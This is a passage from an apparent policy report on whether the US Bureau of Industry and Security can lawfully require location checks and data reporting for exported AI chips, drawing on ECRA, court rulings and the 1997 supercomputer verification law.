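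The licence holder may also be unable to add the feature. A server builder can't rewrite the firmware in Nvidia's chips, so it would depend on Nvidia to make them respond to a timing check. Clause (5)(A) allows conditions on persons "with respect to" a licence and doesn't mention licence holders. BIS might use that wording to bind Nvidia directly, but it would probably not need to, because Nvidia would have a strong commercial reason to supply the feature if server builders couldn't get licences for chips without it.

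No court appears to have ruled on whether ECRA lets BIS require a feature in a product. A location requirement is more likely than most to be upheld, because it produces information that BIS may already demand, and existing chips can probably support it with new firmware. A feature that slowed or disabled a chip abroad, which Burga also suggests, would have less support in the statute. It would produce no information and identify nothing, so BIS would have to rely on the general wording of clauses (5)(A), (7) and (16).

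### Later owners and chips already abroad

Suppose the Malaysian data centre sells 100 of its servers to another Malaysian company. This is an in-country transfer, which ECRA covers even when both companies are foreign. If the sale needs a licence, BIS can put the same location terms in that licence. If it doesn't, the data centre is still bound by the resale term, which it would break by selling to a company that refused the checks.

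The new owner could be liable too. Section 4819(a)(2)(E), quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), prohibits anyone from buying, storing, using or transferring an item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. A company that bought the servers knowing that the seller had breached its licence would fall under this ban.

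An owner who knew nothing about the licence would be in a stronger position, but BIS can impose civil penalties for some violations without proving knowledge. BIS accused the delivery company FedEx of helping customers ship aircraft parts to companies in France and Pakistan that were on the Entity List. FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the one on the list. FedEx settled for $500,000, then sued to challenge BIS's policy of imposing penalties without proof of knowledge, and lost.

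The case concerned people who cause or assist a violation. A reseller that unknowingly helped a buyer escape the checks might be one of them. But an innocent later owner could argue that the licence never required it to do anything, so its silence did not violate the licence. A written agreement with each new owner would remove that defence, so the resale term requires one.

Chips exported before BIS wrote the condition are even harder to track. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence under clause (5)(B), so it could hold back undelivered servers until the company accepted new terms. It has no such leverage over servers already in use, many of which it never licensed.

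BIS could instead demand information under clause (8) or section 4820(a)(2), neither of which depends on a licence. Section 4820(a)(2) applies to anyone "subject to the provisions" of the law. The operator of a foreign data centre would argue that merely keeping a chip where it is doesn't make a company subject to the law, since that is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. BIS would reply that the chip remains under US export rules wherever it goes. Even if BIS won, it would have trouble enforcing the demand against a company with no business in the United States.

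A more practical approach is to attach a condition to the next licence. If the data centre wanted another 500 servers, BIS could require it to account for those it already had. That condition would relate closely enough to the new sale, because selling to a buyer that has lost its last shipment is risky.

### A condition, a notice or a general rule

BIS can impose location requirements on one sale, one company or the whole industry, and each approach has a different legal basis.

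An individual condition under clause (5)(A) is the most flexible. BIS can ask for monthly checks from a new reseller and yearly ones from an established cloud company. Other companies won't know the terms, and the applicant can turn down the licence if it finds them too burdensome. But BIS has to repeat the work for every licence, and the condition doesn't cover sales that don't need a licence.

Under clause (15), BIS may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. BIS could have used such a notice to make Super Micro apply for licences to sell to its Southeast Asian buyer, even though the general rules didn't require them. Clause (15), as worded, covers only the need for a licence, so BIS would have to add location checks to the licences that followed the notice. The buyer could also switch to another server builder that had received no notice.

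The wording of clause (15) sets a further limit, because it refers only to a licence "required to export", while neighbouring clauses also list reexports and in-country transfers. A foreign reseller could argue that BIS can't use a notice to control the reseller's sales. BIS would probably answer that clause (16) covers those sales.

A general rule amends the EAR and applies to everyone it covers. BIS could require the same location terms in every licence for advanced chips, or add them to a licence exception. It could also rely on clauses (7) and (8) to require checks and reports for sales that need no licence. A general rule could therefore reach sales that individual licence conditions miss, but it would affect far more companies and give opponents more to object to.

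The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them, requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it. ECRA exempts functions carried out under it from most of the APA, including the comment requirement (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). BIS may still ask for comments, but it could adopt a location rule without them.

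Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed change to the EAR and to explain its purpose. The section sets no waiting period and doesn't give the committees a vote. The duty doesn't apply to an individual condition or notice, because neither amends the EAR.

### Which court challenges remain

ECRA's exemption from the APA also removes the usual way to challenge most BIS decisions in court. Without it, a company could ask a court to strike down a location rule as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because BIS had ignored evidence that timing checks were unreliable.

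A company can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. As the D.C. Circuit explained in FedEx's case, the challenger must meet three requirements:

- Congress has not expressly barred all court review.
- The challenger has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

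An ordinary mistake in reading a statute is not enough for such a claim to succeed. The judges called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. They also deferred to the government on national security and foreign policy, which made FedEx's case even harder to win.

Most of the sample condition would easily pass this test, because ECRA contains no specific ban on location checks, reports or product features. But its ban on fees is short, clear and mandatory, so a company that had to pay BIS before the agency would process its application could have a credible case.

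Opponents might also cite the policy limits in section 4811. Congress wanted export controls to focus on core technologies and BIS to keep evaluating their effect on American competitiveness. It also advised restraint in controlling goods that are widely available from foreign sources. Section 4811(11) allows BIS to use its powers only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed there.

Those objectives conflict. The section also calls for strong monitoring and the protection of American military superiority, and the most advanced AI chips are a core technology. A court might intervene if BIS never considered competitiveness, but it would be unlikely to find a clear and mandatory ban on location checks in such general goals.

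Constitutional claims also remain possible. FedEx argued that punishing it without proof of knowledge violated due process, but the trial court dismissed the claim and FedEx did not appeal that part of the ruling. A company accused of breaking a location condition can also object. Section 4821(a) makes an exception for the civil penalty procedure, which includes a formal hearing, and a criminal defendant can argue in court that BIS had no power to impose the condition. But waiting to be charged is risky, and a company that depends on export licences may prefer to comply.

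### The argument from Loper Bright

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. An opponent of location conditions would argue that BIS can no longer rely on broad readings of words such as "conditions" and "necessary", and that the decisions in the FedEx and Changji cases date from a time when courts deferred more to agencies.

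In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) examines how BIS uses the term "national security" to add companies to the Entity List. She thinks *Loper Bright* could threaten those decisions but expects courts to uphold them. She advises BIS to explain its reasons and cite the specific provisions of ECRA that support them. It would make sense for BIS to do the same for a location rule.

BIS has a stronger reply than Moloney's forecast. *Loper Bright* rests on the APA's instruction that courts decide questions of law, and ECRA is exempt from the section that contains it. The two 2022 decisions also didn't rely on *Chevron*. The judges treated the *ultra vires* standard as even harder for challengers to meet than *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* doesn't remove the main obstacle to a challenge.

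*Loper Bright* could still matter in a penalty or criminal case, where the court might interpret the statute without that obstacle. Even then, BIS would be relying on an express power to impose conditions. The sample's checks and reports should hold up if a court interprets clauses (5)(A) and (8) independently. The feature term is less secure, because a judge who owed BIS no deference could decide that "measures for compliance" covers only what companies do, not how they design chips.

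### The tariff ruling and major questions

The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrow view of another trade power in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to tax them.

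Part of the Court's reasoning could help an opponent of mandatory chip features. The government had argued that if IEEPA let the President ban imports altogether, it must also allow the milder step of a tariff. The Court rejected this because tariffs are different in kind from the other powers in the statute. An opponent could argue that dictating product design is also different in kind, so a power to refuse a licence doesn't imply a power to demand a new feature.

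The comparison has two weaknesses. First, taxation is a separate power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and the Court found no other statute in which "regulate" included the power to tax. A location feature, by contrast, raises no revenue and helps enforce an existing export control. Second, clause (5)(A) expressly gives BIS the power to set conditions, so BIS doesn't need to infer it from its power to refuse a licence.

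Clause (16) gives BIS further support. The Court contrasted IEEPA with a 1962 trade law that lets the President take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and described that wording as sweeping. Clause (16) is similar but slightly narrower because it covers action that "is necessary", which leaves a court more room to disagree with BIS about what is needed.

The ruling also involved the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's use of a power of vast economic or political importance. Opponents of a worldwide tracking rule could argue that it would transform the trade in one of America's most valuable exports, based on general language that BIS had never used for that purpose. They could also cite the tariff case as evidence that the doctrine applies to foreign trade.

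The votes don't support that last claim. Only two other justices joined the section of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion on the major questions doctrine, so the section is not the opinion of the Court (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Three other justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. The three dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Even Roberts limited his point to tariffs and left open whether it extends to other foreign affairs powers.

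Commentators disagree about the future of the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review considers it more tenuous after the ruling. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the question unsettled and thinks the ruling may reshape delegated powers well beyond trade.

If the doctrine did apply to ECRA, much would depend on the scale of the requirement. Roberts compared the tariffs with earlier cases involving $430 billion in student loans and nearly $50 billion in aid to landlords and tenants. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware and landmark servers would cost well under $20 million in the first year. Opponents would also count lost sales, which could reach billions of dollars if foreign buyers rejected chips that report their location. The lost-sales argument would carry some weight against a rule for every advanced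 chip sold abroad, but very little against a condition on 500 servers bound for Malaysia.

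## Record-keeping rules and access in digital form

Even if BIS can lawfully demand location reports on those 500 servers, it still has to get the data in a form it can use. The EAR already require companies to keep records and hand them over, but most of these rules date from 1996 and suit contracts and letters better than signals from chips.

### What companies must keep

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762* covers exports, known reexports, in-country transfers and diversions, and other transactions subject to the EAR. Section 762.2 lists the records that companies must keep, such as contracts, notes, correspondence and financial records, and ends with a catch-all for other records about the transaction. The duty extends only to records that a company has "made or obtained", so it does not require a company to start recording where its chips are.

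The catch-all slightly narrows the gap Avellar and Grunewald found over inventory logs. A server builder in California that receives an inventory from its Malaysian buyer as part of a sale probably has to keep it. But the builder has no duty to ask for an inventory, and the buyer has no general duty to make one.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend the rule to inventory records. The rule's list of records already has an entry for certain exported firearms, covering their serial number, make, model and calibre. A similar entry for chips would help BIS identify which chips had left the United States, but not where they are now.

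Section 762.3 exempts some records that could help trace a missing shipment, including freight forwarders' vessel logs and inspection certificates. The general record-keeping duty may also not cover the buyer, because it applies only to participants under US jurisdiction and to anyone, in any country, whom another part of the EAR requires to keep records. A Malaysian data centre with no US business could argue that it falls into neither group, so BIS would do better to name the data centre in the licence.

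Companies must keep records for five years from the export, the last known resale or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. If a company ships a server in 2027 and learns that the buyer resold it in 2029, it must keep the records until 2034. Once BIS asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without permission.

### Electronic copies

Section 762.5 lets companies replace original records with digital copies. The storage system must be able to print every record on paper, preserve the first version, and log who made each change and when. These safeguards would make it harder to alter a chip's location records after an investigation begins.

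But the section treats an electronic record as a picture of a document. A system that stores digital images must be able to find a transaction's records by the names of the parties, the country or a document number, but it doesn't have to find them by a chip's serial number. If BIS recovered a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, the seller could be unable to match it to a sale even if its archive met every requirement.

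The section also does not require a format that other software can read. A scanned printout of several thousand timing checks would probably comply. A condition on data access therefore has to specify the file format as well as the data.

### One location record at five levels of access

Suppose a chip in a Malaysian data centre answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds. The server's operator stores the chip's identity, the time, the delay and the result. BIS's access to that record depends on which of the five levels applies.

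| Level of access | What the existing rules provide | What BIS would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept on file | Five years' storage, if a company covered by the rules has the record | A duty to run the check and record the result |
| Records on request | Production of any record that the EAR or a licence requires | Nothing, once a company has to keep the record |
| Periodic reports | No general schedule | Dates and a file format |
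| Reports when something is wrong | Voluntary disclosure of violations | A duty to report missed checks by a deadline |
| Direct access to live data | Equipment and staff to help officials at an examination | A permanent connection |

The existing rules therefore give BIS records only on request, and only if someone has made them. One sentence in a licence could add a duty to keep the results of timing checks. BIS could then request those results too, because section 762.7 lets it demand any record that a licence requires.

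BIS first asks a company in the United States to cooperate voluntarily. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. A company abroad must produce its records as soon as BIS asks, but the section provides no court procedure for making it comply.

ECRA gives BIS wider power to obtain information than part 762 does. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* covers "any other information" in subsection (a)(2), whether or not a company had to keep it. Subsection (c) lets courts enforce subpoenas for records "regardless of format", so a company can't refuse because the record is a database. The subpoena procedure works for existing records but is poorly suited to a live connection. If a company cut the connection, BIS would more naturally suspend the licence or seek a penalty for violating the licence.

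BIS has already used a licence condition to require repeated reports about where someone works. The law firm Procopio's *New BIS export license conditions* describes this condition, which appears in licences for employees who work with controlled technology. The employer must send BIS an update every year, even if nothing has changed, and must report an employee's move to a different division or location. A monthly report on 4,000 chips would be far larger, but it would be the same kind of duty.

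### The duty to keep up with technology

Section 4820(i) directs BIS to hold down reporting costs and keep up with information technology, which is a good reason to accept digital reports in place of paper ones. The data-centre rule in the Federal Register (2024) required validated end users to send their inventory reports in a marked package to a room in Washington. That method would be hard to defend for monthly reports on thousands of chips. If a data centre already collects the results automatically, sending BIS a file should cost less than preparing a written report.

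The section gives much weaker support for live access. It governs the design of reporting requirements and doesn't expand the information that BIS may demand. A company could even cite the section's limit on costs to oppose a live feed. BIS would then need evidence that the extra speed mattered, for instance that smugglers could move chips out of reach between monthly checks.

Section 4820(i) also sets no deadline for revising the rules. Because ECRA exempts BIS from most APA review, a company would struggle to make BIS modernise its forms or to challenge a costly one.

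### What BIS's computers can receive

In August 2024, Senate investigators asked BIS to demonstrate its computer systems. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the core systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork fixes.

Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time. Some searches needed an exact match, so typing "Inc." instead of "Incorporated" could miss a company that was in the database. The system often failed to export complete results to Excel, so several analysts ran overlapping searches and combined their spreadsheets by hand to get a full set.

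The system for investigations was no better suited to location data. Officers had to upload documents one at a time, and the system didn't accept Excel files. It couldn't search the text inside documents, so officers had to open each file. In a 2022 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, BIS staff estimated that they spent about 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it.

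If each of the 500 servers contains eight chips, monthly checks would produce 48,000 results a year from one data centre. Monthly checks of the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's tracking software already covers would produce 1.2 million. An ordinary database could easily handle either number, but staff could not review that many results by opening files one by one.

BIS officials told the investigators that modernisation would cost $100 million at once or $25 million a year for four years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) has since mentioned a modernised website and plans for a better online form for tips about violations. But a better website doesn't show that BIS can match chip identities to licences, and Avellar and Grunewald still described its technology as outdated in July 2026. They propose an online platform where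 companies would upload documents for automatic review.

Until BIS has something like that, reports of missed checks would be more useful to it than raw data. BIS could also have an outside operator compare the chips with their licences, but would still need a way to audit the operator's work.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before collecting information from the public. *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, explains that OMB must decide whether the agency needs the information to do its job.

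ECRA doesn't free BIS from this duty. ECRA's exemption covers parts of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contains the APA, while the PRA is in title 44. BIS accepts that the PRA applies. It relied on ECRA to skip public comment on its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip licences for China, but still listed five OMB-approved information collections that the rule involved.

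The Office of Management and Budget's *§ 1320.3 Definitions* (2011) apply the PRA when an agency imposes identical reporting or record-keeping requirements on ten or more persons within 12 months. A condition in one licence for one data centre would not reach that number. But the count includes independent companies to which the first recipient will pass the requirement. If BIS put the same condition in four licences, and each holder had to pass it on to two independent data centre companies, it would reach 12 companies and need approval. A general rule automatically counts as reaching ten or more persons.

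Applying for a licence is voluntary, but that wouldn't exempt BIS from the PRA, because the definition of a collection of information covers information that people must supply to obtain a benefit. It also covers automated methods of monitoring compliance. Having the data sent to a private operator wouldn't exempt BIS either, since an agency also sponsors a collection when it requires one person to give information to another.

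The definition excludes physical objects, so a request to mail in a chip would probably not need approval, although a form sent with it might. It also excludes facts that an agency's employees observe directly, such as an inspector's own count. BIS might argue that a timing check from its own landmark server is direct observation, but that argument is weak because the regulation expressly mentions technological monitoring.

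Past practice supports this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls of High Performance Computers* (2005) sought renewed approval for records that foreign buyers kept on their use of American supercomputers, although it expected only 22 respondents. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, sought OMB approval for supercomputer reports even though Congress had required them in a 1997 statute.

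The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might try to collect location reports under an existing approval, number 0694-0122, which covers licensing responsibilities. In January 2026 it used that approval for reports of laboratory tests on chips. But BIS has described most of the activities under that number as exchanges of documents between the parties to a sale, with nothing sent to the agency, so monthly data on thousands of chips would be a poor fit.

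A new approval takes time. To add questions to its voluntary tip form in February 2026, BIS had to invite public comments for 60 days before it sent the request to OMB. BIS can ask for a faster review, as *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088* (Albanese, 2023) did for a new duty to notify BIS of certain chip exports. Without emergency review, BIS may have to invite comments on a location report even though ECRA lets it adopt the underlying rule without them.

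BIS could lose its main means of enforcing a location-data condition if it imposed the condition without OMB approval. Nobody can face a penalty for failing to comply with a covered collection of information that lacks a valid OMB control number, and OMB's definition of a penalty includes denying, suspending or revoking a licence.

OMB also considers whether an agency can process the information "in a useful and timely fashion". The Senate findings would weaken BIS's case if it asked for raw location data without a system to read them. OMB would count the cost of tracking technology as part of the burden on companies, but BIS could exclude any costs it showed to be a normal part of their business. The spread of Nvidia's software may make that easier to show.

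### Who may see the data

Section 4820(h) protects location reports from public release. BIS must withhold information that it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements or enforcement, even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce can release the information only after deciding that doing so is in the national interest.

Congress has much greater access. Either the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request the data, so the majority party can't block a request from the minority. The committee may disclose confidential information only if the full committee decides that withholding it would harm the national interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can also see the data, but its staff may pass on confidential information only to Congress.

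BIS must share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, as long as intelligence and law enforcement sources stay protected. It can share data with other agencies case by case. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls report says* describes a GAO recommendation that BIS give agencies involved in licensing access to all relevant information and consult them before changing licence conditions. A company that sends data to BIS should therefore expect other departments to see it.

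The confidentiality rules don't specify when BIS may share a foreign buyer's location data with another government, and they don't clearly bind a private company that runs landmark servers. If BIS used such a company, it should make confidentiality a condition of certification. The buyer's country may also restrict what data can leave it.

### Searches and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as individuals. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The law gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing.

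Under BIS's procedure, American companies can contest a subpoena in court before handing over records. A live feed would remove that chance, because officials could look at the data at any time and the company might never know what they had looked for.

Opponents could also cite *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, a 2023 case in which a federal appeals court struck down the department's rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry location-tracking devices. The court held that the fisheries statute didn't authorise the requirement and that the department hadn't properly addressed the owners' privacy concerns. The ruling relied on the APA, from which ECRA is largely exempt, but a company could still bring a constitutional claim against BIS.

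BIS's best reply depends on who objects. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian data centre's constitutional objection would therefore have little chance of success. Nvidia or an American cloud company would have a stronger case, especially if BIS wanted access to its computers in the United States.

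BIS could also argue that tracking a chip is less intrusive than tracking a person. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for a week or more of mobile phone location records, largely because they reveal so much about a person's private life. A chip's location reveals where a company keeps its equipment. BIS could add that the company accepted the condition in return for the licence, although there are limits on which rights the government can require a company to give up for a permit.

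These replies should be enough to defend monthly reports that contain only location results. They are a weaker defence of unlimited access to a company's network, which could expose information that BIS doesn't need to find diverted chips.

The trade-secret objection also gets stronger as the amount of data increases. A list of sites and chip counts could help a competitor estimate a cloud company's capacity. A live feed could also show when a new cluster starts up and how often it fails. If hackers broke into BIS's systems, they might get a current map of the world's AI data centres.

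In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. But a company that submits data knowing how the government may use them has a much weaker claim. A licence condition gives the company notice of those uses, and section 4820(h) limits disclosure.

BIS could reduce both objections by requiring less data. Nvidia's software collects data on workload, power use and errors, none of which BIS needs to confirm a chip's location. The licence condition could limit the routine report to the chip's identity, the time of the check, and whether the chip passed. If a chip failed, BIS could request the underlying measurements for that chip alone.

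## Supercomputer licences and the 1997 verification law

The Commerce Department once demanded much more of foreign supercomputer buyers than it would by requiring a monthly file listing each chip and whether it passed its check. The department's licence conditions let inspectors see who had used a machine, when, and which programs they had run. In 1997 Congress ordered the department to verify every powerful computer that American companies sent to about 50 countries. BIS worked under both systems for years, so its record can be used to compare the checks it chose to make with those Congress required.

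### The safeguards in supercomputer licences

Until 2006, Supplement No. 3 to part 742 of the EAR listed 36 safeguards that BIS could impose when it licensed a supercomputer. BIS consulted other agencies and told the exporter which safeguards applied. The buyer then signed a plan accepting them. BIS could also ask the buyer's government to certify the plan and to report any event, such as a change of owner, that might undermine it.

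Some safeguards restricted where the computer could go. The buyer had to keep it in one secure building and needed BIS's written permission to transfer it within the country or send it to another. Others controlled access. Security staff had to issue passwords and change them often, nationals of embargoed countries needed BIS's permission to use the computer, and remote terminals outside the site were generally forbidden.

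The restrictions on moving the computer produced no regular data, though an honest buyer would have told BIS before moving it. Other safeguards produced data at all five levels of access.

| Level of access | Supercomputer safeguard |
|---|---|
| Records kept on file | Security staff check usage logs daily and keep them for at least a year |
| Records on request | The buyer shows officials its logs of users, dates and computing time, and accepts inspections at short notice |
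| Periodic reports | Staff report monthly on usage and safeguards, and an independent consultant audits the site every quarter |
| Reports when something is wrong | The buyer reports suspected violations to the exporter, which must tell BIS immediately |
| Direct access to live data | The exporter keeps a remote connection for inspecting work in progress |

BIS could require the remote connection, but only the exporter's staff or representatives could use it, so officials still relied on the company to report what it found.

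Many of these terms were far more intrusive than a location check. Security staff could stop a running program and examine its output, and inspectors could read users' files. BIS usually asked less of banks, insurers and other buyers with routine commercial uses.

BIS imposed the safeguards under the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that the Act expired in August 1994 and that presidents kept the controls in force through emergency orders under IEEPA, the law in the tariff case. Congress revived the Act only from November 2000 to August 2001. BIS therefore had weaker legal authority for its detailed data conditions than it would have today, because ECRA is permanent and expressly mentions conditions. The practice shows that BIS believed it could impose such conditions, but not that a court would have agreed.

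The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the supplement in April 2006 but kept the requirement for a safeguard plan. The standard plan in its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* was shorter, but it required buyers to hold at least two years of usage data, "retrievable and available for review by BIS". This was effectively a data access condition, although the data concerned the computer's use more than its location.

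The requirement was still in force in August 2026, according to *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Code of Federal Regulations. An application to send a high performance computer to one of the listed countries had to include a plan signed by the end user. For AI chips, the next two paragraphs of the supplement required only a purchase order and the total processing performance of the shipment.

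### What Congress ordered in 1997

The 1997 law was a response to a relaxation of the rules. In 1996 the executive branch sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to military buyers in Tier 3, but for civilian buyers the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS. Between those speeds, the exporter decided for itself whether a buyer was civilian.

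As a result, BIS had no licence to attach safeguards to. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 several computers were exported without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress responded with sections 1211 to 1215 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 (Public Law 105-85), which became law on 18 November 1997.

The text, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, covers computers above 2,000 MTOPS bound for Tier 3 countries. Section 1211 created a notice procedure:

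1. The exporter tells the Commerce Department about the proposed sale.
2. Within 24 hours, Commerce passes the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which later became part of the State Department.
3. Commerce and the other agencies have ten days to object in writing.
4. If any of them objects, the exporter needs a licence. If none does, it may ship the computer.

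Section 1213 required the Secretary of Commerce to conduct a post-shipment verification of every computer covered, whether or not it had needed a licence. The Secretary also had to send Congress an annual list of the computers exported, with the result of each check or a detailed explanation of why it had not been done.

Congress limited the President's power to narrow these duties. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), a change to the 2,000 MTOPS threshold could take effect only after a 180-day congressional review, and a change to the list of countries only after a 120-day review. The President could not remove China or Russia from the list, because the law barred the removal of nuclear-weapon states outside NATO.

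The Bureau of Export Administration began the notice procedure on 3 February 1998, eleven weeks after the law passed. Its *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) amended the licence exception that exporters had been using, so a sale could go ahead without an individual licence and still be subject to the new duties.

### What the notices and inspections found

Exporters sent 938 notices in about the first 13 months. The agencies allowed 828 sales and objected to 101, and Commerce returned nine notices, mostly because they were incomplete. The 101 sales that drew objections needed a licence. Commerce approved 16 of them, denied six and returned 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters then offered the buyer a computer just slow enough to need no licence.

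All 16 licences prohibited resale without Commerce's approval, required compliance with a safeguard plan, and required the exporter to confirm that the computer had been delivered and installed. The mandate had brought these sales back into the licensing system, where BIS could use its ordinary power to set conditions.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections and the Defense Department 55, while Commerce raised three. Commerce explained that an agency often did not object once another had. Even so, the notice procedure seems to have mattered partly because it let agencies less concerned with trade than Commerce stop a sale.

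American companies exported 390 covered computers in the law's first year, and GAO found that Commerce had completed inspections of only 104 of them, or 27 per cent.

| Destination | Exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

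China was the main obstacle to these checks. Its government allowed none before June 1998, citing sovereignty, and then agreed to some under a legally non-binding arrangement. The arrangement didn't cover 82 computers shipped without a Chinese end-user certificate, because American rules had not required exporters to get one. BIS began requiring the certificate for computers shipped after 11 February 1999. Commerce considered it "futile" to try to visit those already in China.

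Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. These ratings are less reassuring because they exclude the check that found a problem, which Commerce had not finished. In that case, a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

Officials also doubted the value of the checks because an inspector could confirm a computer's serial number and address but learn much less about what it did for the rest of the year. Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and predicted that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer as speeds rose and prices fell. It gave GAO no analysis to support the prediction and could not name a check on other goods that it had missed because of the visits.

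GAO's 2004 report covered the ordinary system, in which Commerce chose what to inspect. From 2000 to 2002, Commerce checked 428 of the 7,680 licences it had approved for countries of concern, or about 6 per cent, although 99 per cent of those licences carried conditions. Inspectors rated 62 checks favourable without seeing the goods. Only five of the 25 companies GAO contacted had a copy of their licence conditions, and some Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of sale.

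Commerce replied to GAO that a check was valid only "at one point in time" and could not guarantee compliance over the life of a licence. This was true of visits, and it is the best argument for monthly timing checks. But more frequent checks would not have helped a buyer comply with conditions it had never seen. BIS agreed to make exporters give buyers the conditions in writing.

### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

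By August 1999, the administration considered computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS so widely available that they were "uncontrollable", according to the Federal Register (1999). It raised the notice threshold from 2,000 MTOPS to 6,500, but the change could not take effect for 180 days.

At first, raising the notice threshold didn't change the threshold for inspections, so Commerce faced having to visit computers that the administration had stopped trying to control. Congress later linked the two thresholds, and in October 2000 it cut the waiting period for future increases to 60 days.

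The notice threshold was due to reach 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001. By 2004, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters had to file post-shipment reports only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original threshold of 2,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the threshold had stayed at 2,000, Commerce would have had to inspect ordinary office computers across China and India.

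Buyers could also avoid the threshold by linking slower machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because clusters of freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the licensing threshold for a single computer. Congress had required the President to justify higher thresholds in reports so that it could judge what other countries could already obtain, but the reports didn't address clusters.

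In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed well, and so overstated their value for scientific work. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only high-precision arithmetic and weighted it by type of processor:

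adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of high-precision operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. BIS set the new threshold at 0.75, so an ordinary cluster reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector supercomputer at about 0.83 trillion.

The discarded operations have since become valuable again because AI chips do much of their work on short numbers. Total processing performance, the current measure for AI chips, includes these operations. A law that permanently fixed one measure could eventually track the wrong machines.

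### A duty that never formally ended

Congress has not repealed the 1997 law. The House voted down a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. In 2018 Congress repealed most of the Export Administration Act, but the 1997 provisions belong to a separate law and remain in full in the U.S. Code.

The procedure for raising the threshold also remained in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* mentions a report that the President sent to Congress under the law in June 2016. A year later, President Trump delegated the reporting to the Secretary of Commerce.

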